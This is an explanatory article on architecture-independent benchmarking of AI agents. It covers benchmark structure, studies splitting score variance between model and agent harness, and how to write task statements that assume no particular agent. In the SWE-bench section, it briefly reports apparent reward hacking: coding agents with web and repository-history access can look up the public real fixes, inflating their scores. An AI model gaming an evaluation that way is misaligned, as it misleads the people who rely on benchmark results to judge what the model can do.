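# Benchmarking AI agents independently of how they are built

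## What an agent benchmark consists of and where it assumes a particular agent

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act over many steps. The software gives the model information, runs the commands the model writes and determines when the task ends. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a procedure for checking the results. Researchers, developers and buyers use it to compare agents or the models inside them. Agents now write software, operate websites and handle customer requests, so these comparisons influence which models companies build on and which agents they trust with real work.

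Some AI agents converse with a person, some click through web pages, and some type commands into a terminal. Most benchmarks assume one of these kinds. An agent of another kind either cannot take the test or needs a translation layer, which may help or hurt its performance. Its score then reflects both the quality of its work and how well it fits the test. Architecture-independent benchmarking is the attempt to remove the effect of that fit from the score.

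### The parts of a benchmark

Research groups name the parts differently. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) needed one vocabulary to merge the records of 30 benchmarks, and its definitions are unusually exact. It defines an agent as a model paired with a scaffold, also commonly called an agent harness. The model produces text, and the scaffold turns that text into actions, executes them and returns the results. The scaffold also holds the standing instructions, the list of tools, the method for shortening an overlong history, and the rule for stopping. *Messier* counts the scaffold as part of the agent because one model can get substantially different results under different scaffolds.

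The agent acts on an environment, such as a code repository, a website or a business database. A task is also a pair, T = (I, s₀), made up of an instruction I and the environment's starting state s₀. One execution of an agent on a task is a trial, τ. One or more verifiers then examine the trial, and each returns a result rᵢ = vᵢ(τ). A verifier may be a script, an exact comparison with a stored answer, a language model acting as judge, or a person. A scoring rule turns the results into a verdict, S = f(r₁, …, r_N), where 1 means success and 0 failure. The rule may use the result of a single verifier, require every verifier to pass, or compare a summary of the results with a threshold. Krsteski and colleagues found that when every verifier must pass, measured success can be near zero even though many individual checks pass.

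The evaluation harness is the software that sets up the tasks, starts the agent, records the run, applies the verifiers and adds up the scores. It is separate from the agent harness, which is part of the agent being tested. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction. It also distinguishes the transcript of a trial, which is everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. If an agent says it has booked a flight, for example, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

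### One coding task from set-up to score

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Each task comes from an accepted change that resolved a reported issue, modified the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass. These criteria reduced about 90,000 candidate changes to 2,294 tasks.

One of these tasks concerns Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. A user reported that a Sphinx extension wrongly formatted the heading "Other Parameters" when a certain setting was on. The instruction is the text of that report, which includes the suspect lines of code and an example that reproduces the fault. The starting state is the Sphinx repository before the fix.

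An agent with this task would typically search the repository, open a few files, edit one, run some code and stop. At each step, the agent's harness would determine how much of each file and error message the model sees. The evaluation harness takes only the final patch, a list of lines to remove and add. It applies the patch to the repository and runs two groups of tests, all of which must pass: those that the real fix turned from failing to passing, and others (a median of 51 per task) that check whether existing functionality still works.

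Jimenez and colleagues describe a simpler attempt, since they ran models in a single pass and not as agents. They gave SWE-Llama, a model they had trained for the purpose, the report and the full text of the files that the real fix had changed, 1,558 lines in all, and it wrote a patch. The patch edited the right function but treated the setting as always on, so a test that builds documentation with the setting off failed, and the task counted as unresolved.

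Even this bare arrangement contained a design choice outside the model, because something had to pick the files that the model would read. When a keyword search picked them, the model Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the tasks; when the researchers supplied the files that the real fix had edited, it resolved 4.8%. (Those figures are history. Frontier models now exceed 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-curated subset, according to Anthropic.)

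### Five other benchmarks

Terminal-Bench gives the agent a command line and larger technical jobs, such as building a Linux kernel from source or training a machine-learning model. *WebArena*, by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), has 812 tasks on self-hosted websites: a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content manager for an online store. *OSWorld* (2024) has 369 tasks on a full desktop computer. They may involve any application, and scripts set up and check each one. *GAIA* (2023) has 466 questions for a general assistant, which call for browsing the web, using code, and working with PDFs, spreadsheets, images or audio.

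In the sixth, tau-bench (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, *τ-bench*, 2024), the agent works in customer service. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent looks up and changes records under a written company policy. The original settings were an airline and a shop. A later telecom setting gives the customer tools too, and the agent has to guide the customer in using them. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, reports that some tau-bench tasks, even after revision, are still unsolvable or lack a single right outcome.

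### Where a particular agent slips into the test

A benchmark's assumptions about the agent are most visible in its interface, the code through which agents attach to it. *Ready For General Agents?*, an essay from the 2026 blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, compares the interfaces of different benchmarks. For tau-bench, an agent is a function that receives a message from the customer or from a tool and returns the next message. For WebArena, it is a function that returns one browser action from a fixed list, such as clicking, scrolling, typing or opening a tab. For Terminal-Bench, it is a program that receives an environment and executes shell commands in it. A chat agent cannot operate WebArena because it has no way to press a button, and a web-clicking agent cannot converse with tau-bench's customer.

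These interfaces also differ in whether the evaluation harness or the agent controls the loop. The harnesses of tau-bench and WebArena call the agent once per step and keep control between steps, while with the shell interface the agent works in the environment until it is finished. An agent that runs its own loop, such as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, fits the shell interface readily but needs an adapter (code that translates between formats) for the other two.

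The problem remains when a benchmark leaves the interface open. *CUBE* (Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common benchmark interface, compares the actions that four benchmarks provide. OSWorld hard-codes mouse and keyboard actions at screen coordinates. WebArena comes with basic browser controls, which most teams replace with their own. GAIA comes with no tools, so each team has to build its own search tool and document reader. GAIA can therefore test nearly any agent design, but its scores partly reflect the quality of each team's search tool. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) warns more generally that the same model, with the same capability, can look competent under one harness and helpless under another because the available observations and actions differ.

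A benchmark's instructions can also assume a particular agent, though less obviously. Tau-bench puts some of the information an agent needs in the prompt of its own reference agent, mixed with requirements that make sense only for that agent, such as valid JSON output. SWE-bench has no standard instructions on the form a solution should take.

Scoring can also favor a design. The tau-bench verifier compares the final database with the one correct final database, so the agent can look things up in any order. But the verifier also searches the agent's chat messages for required facts, such as the strings "54.04" and "41.64" in one task, and an agent that put the same figures in an attached document would fail. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found a plainer case when they audited their own ComtradeBench, a test of retrieving trade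 records from an unreliable data service. Its scorer gave credit for writing a retry into a log rather than for recovering the records. An agent whose harness keeps such a log would score higher than one that does the same work without logging retries.

### Five levels of openness

The ICLR Blogposts essay sorts agent evaluations into five levels according to how much a tester can vary.

| Level | What the test involves | What a tester can swap | Examples |
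|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agentic skills | One prompt and one text answer, with no environment | The model | GSM8K (school mathematics), HotPotQA (multi-step questions), BFCL (function calls) |
| 2. Domain agent | Multi-step work in one environment with its own interface | The model, or an agent tailored to that benchmark | tau-bench, WebArena, Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench |
| 3. Cross-model harness | Several benchmarks under one evaluation harness, each with its own agent set-up | The model, or a specialized agent on a single benchmark | HAL (Holistic Agent Leaderboard) |
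| 4. Protocol-centric | Many environments behind one protocol, such as a browser or a terminal | The model and any agent that can use the protocol | BrowserGym, Harbor |
| 5. General agent | Many environments, with each agent connecting in its own way | Model, agent and protocol | None when the essay appeared |

Levels 4 and 5 are less distinct than the table suggests. According to the essay, Harbor, a framework for running agents in sealed-off computer environments, cannot test Claude Code as intended, because Harbor works through a command line and Claude Code uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP, an open standard by which agents reach tools and data). But Claude Code also works in a terminal, as do OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran all three in Harbor on 54 benchmarks, using each as the harness its developer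 ships with its own models.

The essay's concern applies better to agents that were developed within one benchmark. Shi and colleagues had to move such agents into Harbor by hand. Where an agent depended too closely on the benchmark's internals, they let the benchmark's design diverge and published two variants, one for the original agent and one for command-line agents.

The scale also measures only which agents can enter the test. An evaluation at level 5 could still have verifiers that reward a habit of one agent family, and its scores might be uninformative about the models.

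### What question the score should answer

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses B(M, H) for the benchmark score of model M under agent harness H. This notation makes it easy to separate three questions that people use the same leaderboard to answer.

To find out which of two models is better to build on, a developer needs to compare B(M₁, H) with B(M₂, H), using the same harness H for both. Strictly, the result holds only for that harness, because a different one can reverse the ranking.

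A company buying a coding assistant wants to know which finished agent is better, so it should compare B(M₁, H₁) with B(M₂, H₂), testing each model in the harness it will run in. The company does not need to know how much of the difference is due to the model.

Someone assessing what a new model lets people do, including people who would misuse it, wants the model's best performance, which is the maximum of B(M, H) over all harnesses H. Nobody can try every harness, so any measured value is a lower bound and can be far below the maximum. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results. A researcher then found that the grading rejected "96.12" where the stored answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, which made exact reproduction impossible. With the bugs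 fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Anthropic changed the test and the harness together, so the increase does not show how much the old harness had held the model back, but it does show that 42% was far too low an estimate of what the model could do.

Published scores rarely come with an explanation of what they are meant to show. Zhang, Xu and colleagues observe that readers take the same number as a fact about a model, about the field's progress, or about an agent, and they argue that only the last reading is well defined. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, criticize a related confusion between ranking systems, measuring capability, and regression testing, in which developers check that a change has broken nothing. A benchmark tied to one agent design is adequate for regression testing because the developers are comparing their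 agent with its own earlier version.

### What "independent of architecture" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three different properties.

The weakest is open access, which means the test accepts an agent of any design, so B(M, H) exists for every H. Open access depends on how the agent connects to the test, and engineers can largely provide it by writing adapters.

A stronger property is invariance, which means that the score does not change with design choices that are irrelevant to the work: B(M, H) = B(M, H′) whenever harnesses H and H′ differ only in such choices. For example, an agent that presses the right button should get the same score whether it picks the button by its screen coordinates or by an identifying number. Deciding which choices are irrelevant is hard, and the answer depends on what the score is used for. If a harness makes the model check its work before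 stopping, someone buying an agent would want the score to include the benefit, while someone comparing models would want to exclude it.

The strongest property is that the score describes the model alone. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues say this requires the harness to leave to the model every decision the benchmark is meant to measure. Where it doesn't, they suggest either returning those decisions to the model or relabeling the score as the performance of a whole system.

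Open access guarantees neither of the others. Even if any agent could have connected to CORE-Bench, one whose harness rounded its figures to two decimal places would still have lost points. ComtradeBench shows that an accessible test can measure very little about the model. Agents reach its data service through three MCP tools, a standard connection, but in the published configuration a fixed harness around those tools retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Two frontier models, Kimi and Claude, each averaged 97.5 points, while a script with no language model scored 96.8.

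The scorer was also flawed, because it gave an invented set of records the same score as the correct one. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found that fixing only the harness or only the scorer was not enough. When they let the models make the decisions again and also checked the submitted records against the true ones, the scores of eight models spread out from 0.974 to 0.000 on a 0-to-1 scale. The zeros are still hard to interpret, because the models now had to write out the cleaned records, and a weak model could fail because it made poor decisions or merely because it miscopied the records.

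No agent benchmark can have the strongest property, taken literally. When a model works over many steps, a harness determines what input it receives at each step and what information carries over to the next, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out. A tester can use a minimal harness, the same harness for every model, or several harnesses, but each score still measures a model and a harness together.

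## How much the agent harness changes the score

If an agent's score depends on both the model and the harness, anyone comparing scores needs to know how much each contributes. Five groups measured this in 2026 by running several models in several harnesses on the same tasks, and their main results conflict. One group reports that changing the harness moved scores far more than changing the model. Another found that changing the harness altered about as many results as rerunning the same agent.

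### Splitting the variance

A made-up example shows what such an experiment can separate. Models A and B both run in harnesses 1 and 2, with these scores:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Model B | 66 | 64 | 65 |
| Harness average | 63 | 67 | 65 |

The two models have the same average, so the model part of the variance is 0. The harness averages are each 2 points from the overall average of 65, so the harness part is 2² = 4. If the effects of model and harness only added up, Model A would score 63 in Harness 1. It scored 60, and each of the other three scores also differs from its predicted value by 3 points. These differences are the interaction, the effect of how well a particular model suits a particular harness, and its part of the variance is 3² = 9. The three parts add up to 13, the total variance of the four scores.

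Model B leads by 6 points in Harness 1, but Model A leads by 6 in Harness 2. The interaction between model and harness causes this reversal. A harness effect alone, however large, would raise or lower both models' scores equally and leave the ranking unchanged.

In general, when every model runs in every harness, each score is a sum:

B(M, H) = μ + α(M) + β(H) + γ(M, H)

Here μ is the overall average score, α(M) is the difference between model M's average and μ, β(H) is the difference between harness H's average and μ, and γ(M, H) is whatever remains. The variances of α, β and γ add up to the total variance in scores. Real experiments have a fourth source of variance, because an agent that repeats the same tasks gets a somewhat different score each time. A study with one run per model-harness pair cannot separate this random variation from γ, the interaction between model and harness.

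Many studies report two simpler figures: the variance of a model's score across harnesses, averaged over the models, and the variance across models within a harness, averaged over the harnesses. The first equals the harness part plus the interaction, and the second equals the model part plus the interaction. In the example, Model A's variance across harnesses is 25 and Model B's is 1, so the first figure is 13. The variance across models is 9 in each harness, so the second figure is 9. These two figures alone don't show that the models have the same average score.

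Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) proved in *MedicalHarness* that this holds for any complete grid with equal numbers of runs. For a fixed model, each harness moves the score away from the model's average by β + γ, the harness effect plus the interaction. When the squares of these distances are averaged over all models, the cross terms cancel. The average variance across harnesses is therefore larger than the average variance across models exactly when the harness part exceeds the model part, whatever the size of the interaction.

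### The case for a large harness effect

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that on long tasks, the choice of harness often matters at least as much as the choice among frontier models of comparable ability. They call this the Binding Constraint Thesis and support it with reasoning from control theory. The harness controls what reaches the model at each step, so information about an error reaches the model only if the harness passes it on. On this view, a better model makes fewer errors, but recovering from them depends on the harness.

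Some of the evidence comes from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer software tasks, the six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in one standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 points, which is about twice the gap between the highest and lowest of the six models. Adding a helper agent that searches the code raised scores by only 2.1 to 2.2 points, but that was enough to swap MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 in the ranking.

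The largest cited gaps come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which ran the same models in SWE-Agent, a harness built for repairing code, and in its own general-purpose harness. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent and 34% in the general harness. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, and o4-mini's scores differed by nearly 48 points. These gaps are too large to be explained by chance. They are stronger evidence that the harness changes scores than that it changes how models rank, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads GPT-5 by 22 points in both harnesses.

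Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the public figures compare harnesses that different teams built with different budgets and that differ in many ways at once. The figures probably also have some selection bias, because a team that reworks its harness has more reason to publish when the score goes up.

Their own experiment controls for more. They ran three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice in each of three versions of a harness. The minimal version had no retries, no checks and no way to shorten the history. The improved version compressed the history, simplified the tool descriptions and retried failed tool calls. The full version also checked every step, watched for loops and contradictions, and could return to an earlier state. These were the average scores, in percent:

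| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved it by 2.5 to 5 points. The variance across harnesses averaged 18.5 squared points, 7.8 times the average variance across models. Both averages include 1.8 squared points from the interaction between model and harness. Without that interaction, the harness accounts for 16.7 squared points and the model for 0.6.

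The design favored this result because Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked models close together on a coding leaderboard and built the harness versions to differ in ways that matter under their theory. The experiment therefore shows that a harness can affect the score more than the model does, but they do not claim that the ratio of 7.8 holds generally.

The paper compared each pair of models across each pair of harnesses, and the order flipped in six of nine comparisons. This count is weaker evidence because three of the flips depend on a lead of half a point, which is one more solved task in 200 attempts.

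They also say their thesis would be refuted if, in a grid of comparable models and harnesses tested on long tasks, the average variance across models exceeded the average variance across harnesses. Wang and colleagues' proof shows that this happens whenever the model part exceeds the harness part. But one formulation of the thesis requires only that the harness part and the interaction together exceed the model part. Data with a strong interaction could therefore satisfy that formulation and still meet the condition for refuting the thesis.

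*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared finished products instead of versions of one design. It ran eight models in six harnesses on 106 offline tasks, such as repairing code, analyzing data and preparing office documents, with one run per combination. Averaged over the models, the harness NanoBot scored 76.2 and OpenClaw 52.4, a gap of 23.8 points. The score multiplies task completion by a language model's rating of how the agent worked. Counting completion alone narrows the gap only to 21.6 points, while leaving out OpenClaw reduces the range of full scores to 14.8 points across the other five harnesses.

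That ranking did not hold in a later, larger round of the benchmark, which covered ten models, seven harnesses and 274 general tasks, so it is hard to attribute the ranking to the products themselves. Yao, Tan and colleagues sorted the tasks into eight overlapping groups by what they require of an agent. NanoBot had the lowest average score in all eight groups, while OpenClaw was within 3 points of the best harness in seven. The models, tasks and scoring had changed between the rounds, so the reversal has no single obvious cause.

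### The case for a small harness effect

Shi and colleagues ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, three times each, in both the harness that the model's developer ships and Terminus-2, a terminal harness that all eight models shared. Most of the variation in scores came from differences in difficulty between benchmarks, so they fitted a linear mixed model, a regression that gives each benchmark its own baseline and estimates one constant effect for each model and one for each harness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest and lowest model effects differed by 0.451, and the highest and lowest harness effects by 0.087.

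Shi and colleagues conclude that harness design can affect performance but does not substitute for a capable model. Their figures support this, though the harness effect of 0.087, or 8.7 percentage points, is not negligible. It is about as large as the effect Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured for two of their three models, and larger than the gap between the first and last of the six leading models on SWE-bench Pro. The model effects look much larger partly because the eight models range from GPT-5-nano to frontier models.

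Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, asked whether changing the harness alters the results more than rerunning the same model and harness unchanged. They tested seven models, from a small open-weight Qwen to Claude Opus 5.5, in three harnesses as released. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with long instructions, special file tools, and automatic shortening of the history. The third, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single command-line tool and does not manage the history. The main comparison used 492 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They ran all seven models on the 45 hardest tasks and four of the models on the other 447 as well.

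No harness won overall. On the 45 hardest tasks, each of the three harnesses came first with two of the seven models, and two harnesses tied for first with the remaining model. Averaged over the models, the largest difference between harnesses was 1.5 points. On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average (90% interval −0.9 to 1.2), even though Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step and mini-SWE-agent sends 800.

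Rerunning the hard tasks changed the outcome of a median of 13% of them, from pass to fail or the reverse. Changing the harness also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%. Liu and Han then looked for tasks on which one harness reliably does better than another. With the two Qwen models, they found 12 cases in which one harness passed a task and another failed it in each of two runs. The same harness passed both times in 5 of the 12, about what chance would give. When they compared the two Qwen models in the same harness, the same model passed both times in 10 of 15 such cases.

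The harness did have a real effect in some pairings with a model, and the direction of the effect changed with the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the larger set. A likely cause is that OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, does not ask the model to continue when a response reaches the length limit. 34 of OpenCode's attempts ended that way, and all but one failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks in both runs, but the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart on the larger set. A developer who tested OpenCode with only one of these models would draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

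The harnesses differed most clearly in cost, and the size of the difference depended on the model. The most expensive harness cost 8% more per attempt than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, and 3 to 4 times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. With that model, Claude Code solved 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode 36, a difference that could be due to chance, but each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. A light harness is not always cheaper. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three harnesses because it resends the whole history at every step and took 141 steps on average, compared with 104 for Claude Code.

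### An experiment that separates all four parts

Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. They served every model from the same local setup and gave every harness the same time limit and context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once). Because they had repeated runs of a complete grid, they could separate luck from interaction. These are the shares of the variance, in percent:

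| Kind of task | Model | Harness | Interaction | Run to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculation | 73.2 | 5.3 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| Finding a fact in a long patient history | 47.4 | 25.4 | 14.4 | 12.8 |
| Clinical data workflows | 36.4 | 9.6 | 14.1 | 39.8 |
| Browser work in hospital systems | 73.2 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Average | 57.5 | 12.4 | 11.9 | 18.2 |

The model accounts for the largest share of the variance on average, and for a larger share than the harness in every row. The harness and its interaction with the model together account for about a quarter of the variance.

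Even that quarter is probably somewhat too high. Averaging three runs doesn't remove all the random variation, and what remains differs from pair to pair, so it looks like interaction. In a grid of this size, standard analysis of variance predicts a false interaction about a third as large as the run-to-run share (16 degrees of freedom against 50). That is about 6 of the 12 points on average, and nearly 13 of the 14 for the clinical data workflows, where there may be almost no real interaction.

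Wang and colleagues also found that on the calculation and patient-history tasks, much of the difference in scores between harnesses came from whether the agent delivered an answer at all. For a given model, the share of runs that ended with an answer differed by as much as 54 percentage points across harnesses. With one Qwen model, the harness ZeroClaw hit the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 calculation runs. On the questions that every harness answered, scores differed by only 2 to 6 points in eight of the ten combinations of model and task type. So a harness can lower a score without making the model worse at calculating or reading records.

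### Why the studies disagree

The five experiments differ in nearly every choice that affects the size of the variance parts.

| Study | Models | Harnesses | Runs per combination | What the design leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 3, picked for similar scores | 3 versions of one harness, built to differ | 2 | Whether finished products differ as much |
| Yao, Tan and colleagues, first round | 8 of mixed strength | 6 products | 1 | How much of each difference is luck |
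| Shi and colleagues | 8, from small to frontier | Terminus-2, plus each developer's own | 3 | How a developer's harness works with other developers' models |
| Liu and Han | 7, from small to frontier | 3 coding products | 1 to 3 | Small effects on a single model; other kinds of work, which they tested mainly with one model |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 open-weight models | 5 products | 3 | Whether the shares hold for frontier models |

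The choice of models to test may have the largest effect on how the variance in scores divides between model and harness. In the later round of Harness-Bench, eight of the ten models had averages between 65.8 and 70.7. Calculated from the published averages for those eight, the model part of the variance is about 2 squared points, while the harness part and the interaction together come to about 4. With the same tasks and harnesses, adding the two weakest models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, raises the model part to 27 and the other two parts together to 26. Most of the increase in the harness and interaction parts comes from Qwen3.8, which did very badly in some harnesses.

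Scores on Wang and colleagues' patient-history tasks also depend on the harness. Across all five models, the average variance in scores between harnesses is 0.64 times the average variance between models. This ratio rises to 1.45 when the comparison includes only the three models they treat as the main ones.

The Binding Constraint Thesis is hard to test because it applies only to "comparable" models. Liu and Han's hard tasks, which take a person an hour or more, allow a rough test. Four of their models scored fairly close together: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and HY4-Preview. The model accounts for about 18 squared points of the variance in their scores, the harness for less than 1, and the interaction between the two for about 13, some of which is luck. By the stated test, this result counts against the thesis.

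Zhang, Xu and colleagues could reply that these models are not comparable, since their averages span 10 points, while those of the three models they tested span only 2. "Comparable" has no agreed definition, and they concede that they judged it by leaderboard positions, which themselves depend on the harness. Their thesis also becomes less informative the more alike the models have to be, because models chosen for equal scores vary so little that even a small variance from the harness would be larger.

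The gap also depends on which harnesses are compared. On SWE-bench Verified, Zhang, Xu and colleagues found a gap of 8.5 to 13 points between a bare harness and an elaborate one, while Liu and Han found almost none. One possible reason is that Liu and Han's bare harness, mini-SWE-agent, is a finished product designed to be simple, while the one Zhang, Xu and colleagues used was a baseline with features left out and wordy tool descriptions. The step limit may also have contributed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues stopped every run after 50 steps, which penalizes a harness that wastes steps. Liu and Han allowed many more, and mini-SWE-agent averaged 141 steps with one model. Neither group varied the limit, so this explanation is untested.

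Harnesses that come with a benchmark can differ widely too. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found that the four that ship with tau-bench shift one model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1 and change the ranking of models. A harness can also eliminate the model's effect on the score, as in the original ComtradeBench, where the harness made every important decision. Some measured "harness effects" may only reflect a poor connection between a harness and the test.

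How much a harness feature affects the score depends on the benchmark, partly because some features come into use only on longer tasks. Wang and colleagues found that commercial and open-source harnesses with full context windows automatically summarized the history in only 2% to 5% of runs, so summarizing could explain little of the difference in scores. They also tested a small harness of their own, in which they could switch off one feature at a time. When they capped the model's input at 65,536 tokens, switching off summarizing cut one Qwen model's score on browser tasks from 0.44 to about 0.05, because the history outgrew the limit in 67 of 72 runs. The same change made no clear difference on clinical calculation, which needs far less text.

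Harbor's result also has limitations. In the 54-benchmark experiment, Codex ran only GPT models, Claude Code only Claude models and Gemini CLI only Gemini models. Terminus-2 was the only harness that ran models from more than one family. If GPT models do well in Codex because they suit it particularly well, the regression counts that gain as one Codex would give any model. The regression also assumes that a harness adds the same amount to every model's score on every benchmark, so gains in some cases and losses in others can cancel out. In the worked example, a regression of this form would show a small harness effect and fail to detect the interaction.

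Models plausibly do better in a harness they were trained with. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on recordings from one harness lost as much as 29 points in another, while the models they started from varied far less. Shi and colleagues' smaller test, Harbor-Index, has 82 difficult tasks and shows a similar pattern. GPT-5.5 solved 28.0% of them in Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20.7% in Claude Code and 15.9% in Terminus-2. Shi and colleagues also ran six models from other developers in Claude Code. Three scored lower than they did in Terminus-2, two scored the same and one gained 1.2 points. The six were also weaker models, and each combination of model and harness had a single run, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

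Even on hundreds of tasks, a single run of each harness can misleadingly suggest a harness effect. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice in all three harnesses on their larger set. In the first run, the harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference that disappeared when they combined the runs.

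The same caution applies to a comparison in the later round of Harness-Bench. One DeepSeek model earned full marks on 25 tasks only in Codex and on 31 others only in OpenCode. This would suggest that each harness is better at certain tasks if the pattern held for other models, but the same harness also did better on average with the other nine models on only 21 of those 56 tasks. The other 35 differences may reflect a fit with that particular DeepSeek model, or just luck, and only a rerun could show which.

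## Writing a task that assumes no particular agent

A general benchmark has to give the same task description to a chat agent, a browser agent and an agent that writes its own scripts. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) calls the relevant standard task validity, meaning that an agent should succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. A task violates this standard if a capable agent fails because the description omits where to save the answer.

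### The parts of a task statement

A complete task statement covers the goal, the information available, the permitted actions and their effects, the form of the answer, the limits on time and money, and the event that ends the run. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, wrote such statements so that one agent could attempt two sets of puzzle games and Terminal-Bench with no change to its code or prompts.

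The Terminal-Bench version contains the original instruction and a time budget in seconds. It explains that the task's files are on a separate file system from the agent's own workspace, and it lists six actions: type into a terminal, read a terminal, open another one, fetch a file, send a file, and finish. Much of the text describes behavior that a newcomer could not guess. For example, the typing action does not wait for a command to complete, and a screen with no new output does not mean that a program has stopped. The run ends when the agent chooses to finish or time runs out, and either way the verifier checks what the agent has left behind.

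Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, measured what such information is worth by taking it away. They adapted 48 tasks from Terminal-Bench and Harness-Bench, wrote six incomplete versions of each, and ran five models in four harnesses. The scoring always used the full requirements. These are the average results, in percent, for the complete statement and for the versions with one part missing:

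| Task statement | Finished the work | Obeyed the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

The zero is largely a result of the design, since an agent can hardly obey a ban that nobody stated. But a benchmark author who forgets to state a rule that the verifier enforces will get the same result by accident.

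The incomplete statements also changed the rankings. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Luna led the five models on complete statements but came fourth and fifth on the average of the incomplete ones. The NullClaw harness asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs with incomplete statements, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for the other three harnesses, but nobody answered the questions. Huang and colleagues estimate that complete answers would have moved NullClaw from 2.3 points behind Codex to 6.4 points ahead, assuming that an agent whose question is answered does as well as one given the full statement from the start.

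Real defects can disrupt a ranking less than vague instructions do. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 points, but the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958). According to Terminal-Bench (2026), one task asked for a query in one database language while its tests expected another. A fault like that probably hurts most agents' scores similarly, whereas agents can respond to a vague instruction in different ways.

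### Too few instructions: SWE-bench

ICLR Blogposts point out that SWE-bench leaves open the form of the solution, how the agent should solve the issue, and how the solution will be checked. Everyone who runs the benchmark therefore has to write those instructions. If one team tells its agent to reproduce the bug before editing anything and another provides only the issue report, their scores come from different tests.

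Permissions can matter more than instructions, because the real fixes are public and an agent may be able to look them up. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain compared scores with and without access to the web and the repository's history on two later benchmarks of the same type. On SWE-bench Pro, removing access lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score from 87.1% to 73.0% and that of Composer 2.5, a model from the coding-tool company Cursor, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 was 2.8 points ahead of Opus 4.6 with access and 4.5 points behind without it. Either rule is defensible, since programmers do look things up, but if the task doesn't state one, each tester's choice can determine which agent ranks higher.

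### Rules for one agent: tau-bench

Tau-bench has the opposite problem. Its prompt contains rules that suit only its reference agent. The prompt gives the agent the role of a customer service worker. In each turn, the agent may message the customer or call a tool, but not both. The agent must also be helpful, follow the company's policy and produce only valid JSON.

One way to separate business policy from agent design is to ask whether the airline would care about a rule if a person did the job. The role passes this test and becomes the goal, which is to resolve the customer's request as far as the policy allows. The turn rule contains two facts that belong in the list of actions, that the agent can write to the customer and that it can use the booking functions. The ban on combining them fails the test, because an agent that looks up three reservations with one script serves the customer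 as well as one that makes three separate calls.

"Be helpful" is too vague to guide an agent or score its work, so it can be removed. "Follow the policy" stays as a constraint. The JSON requirement specifies how one agent's messages reach the benchmark, and an adapter can handle that.

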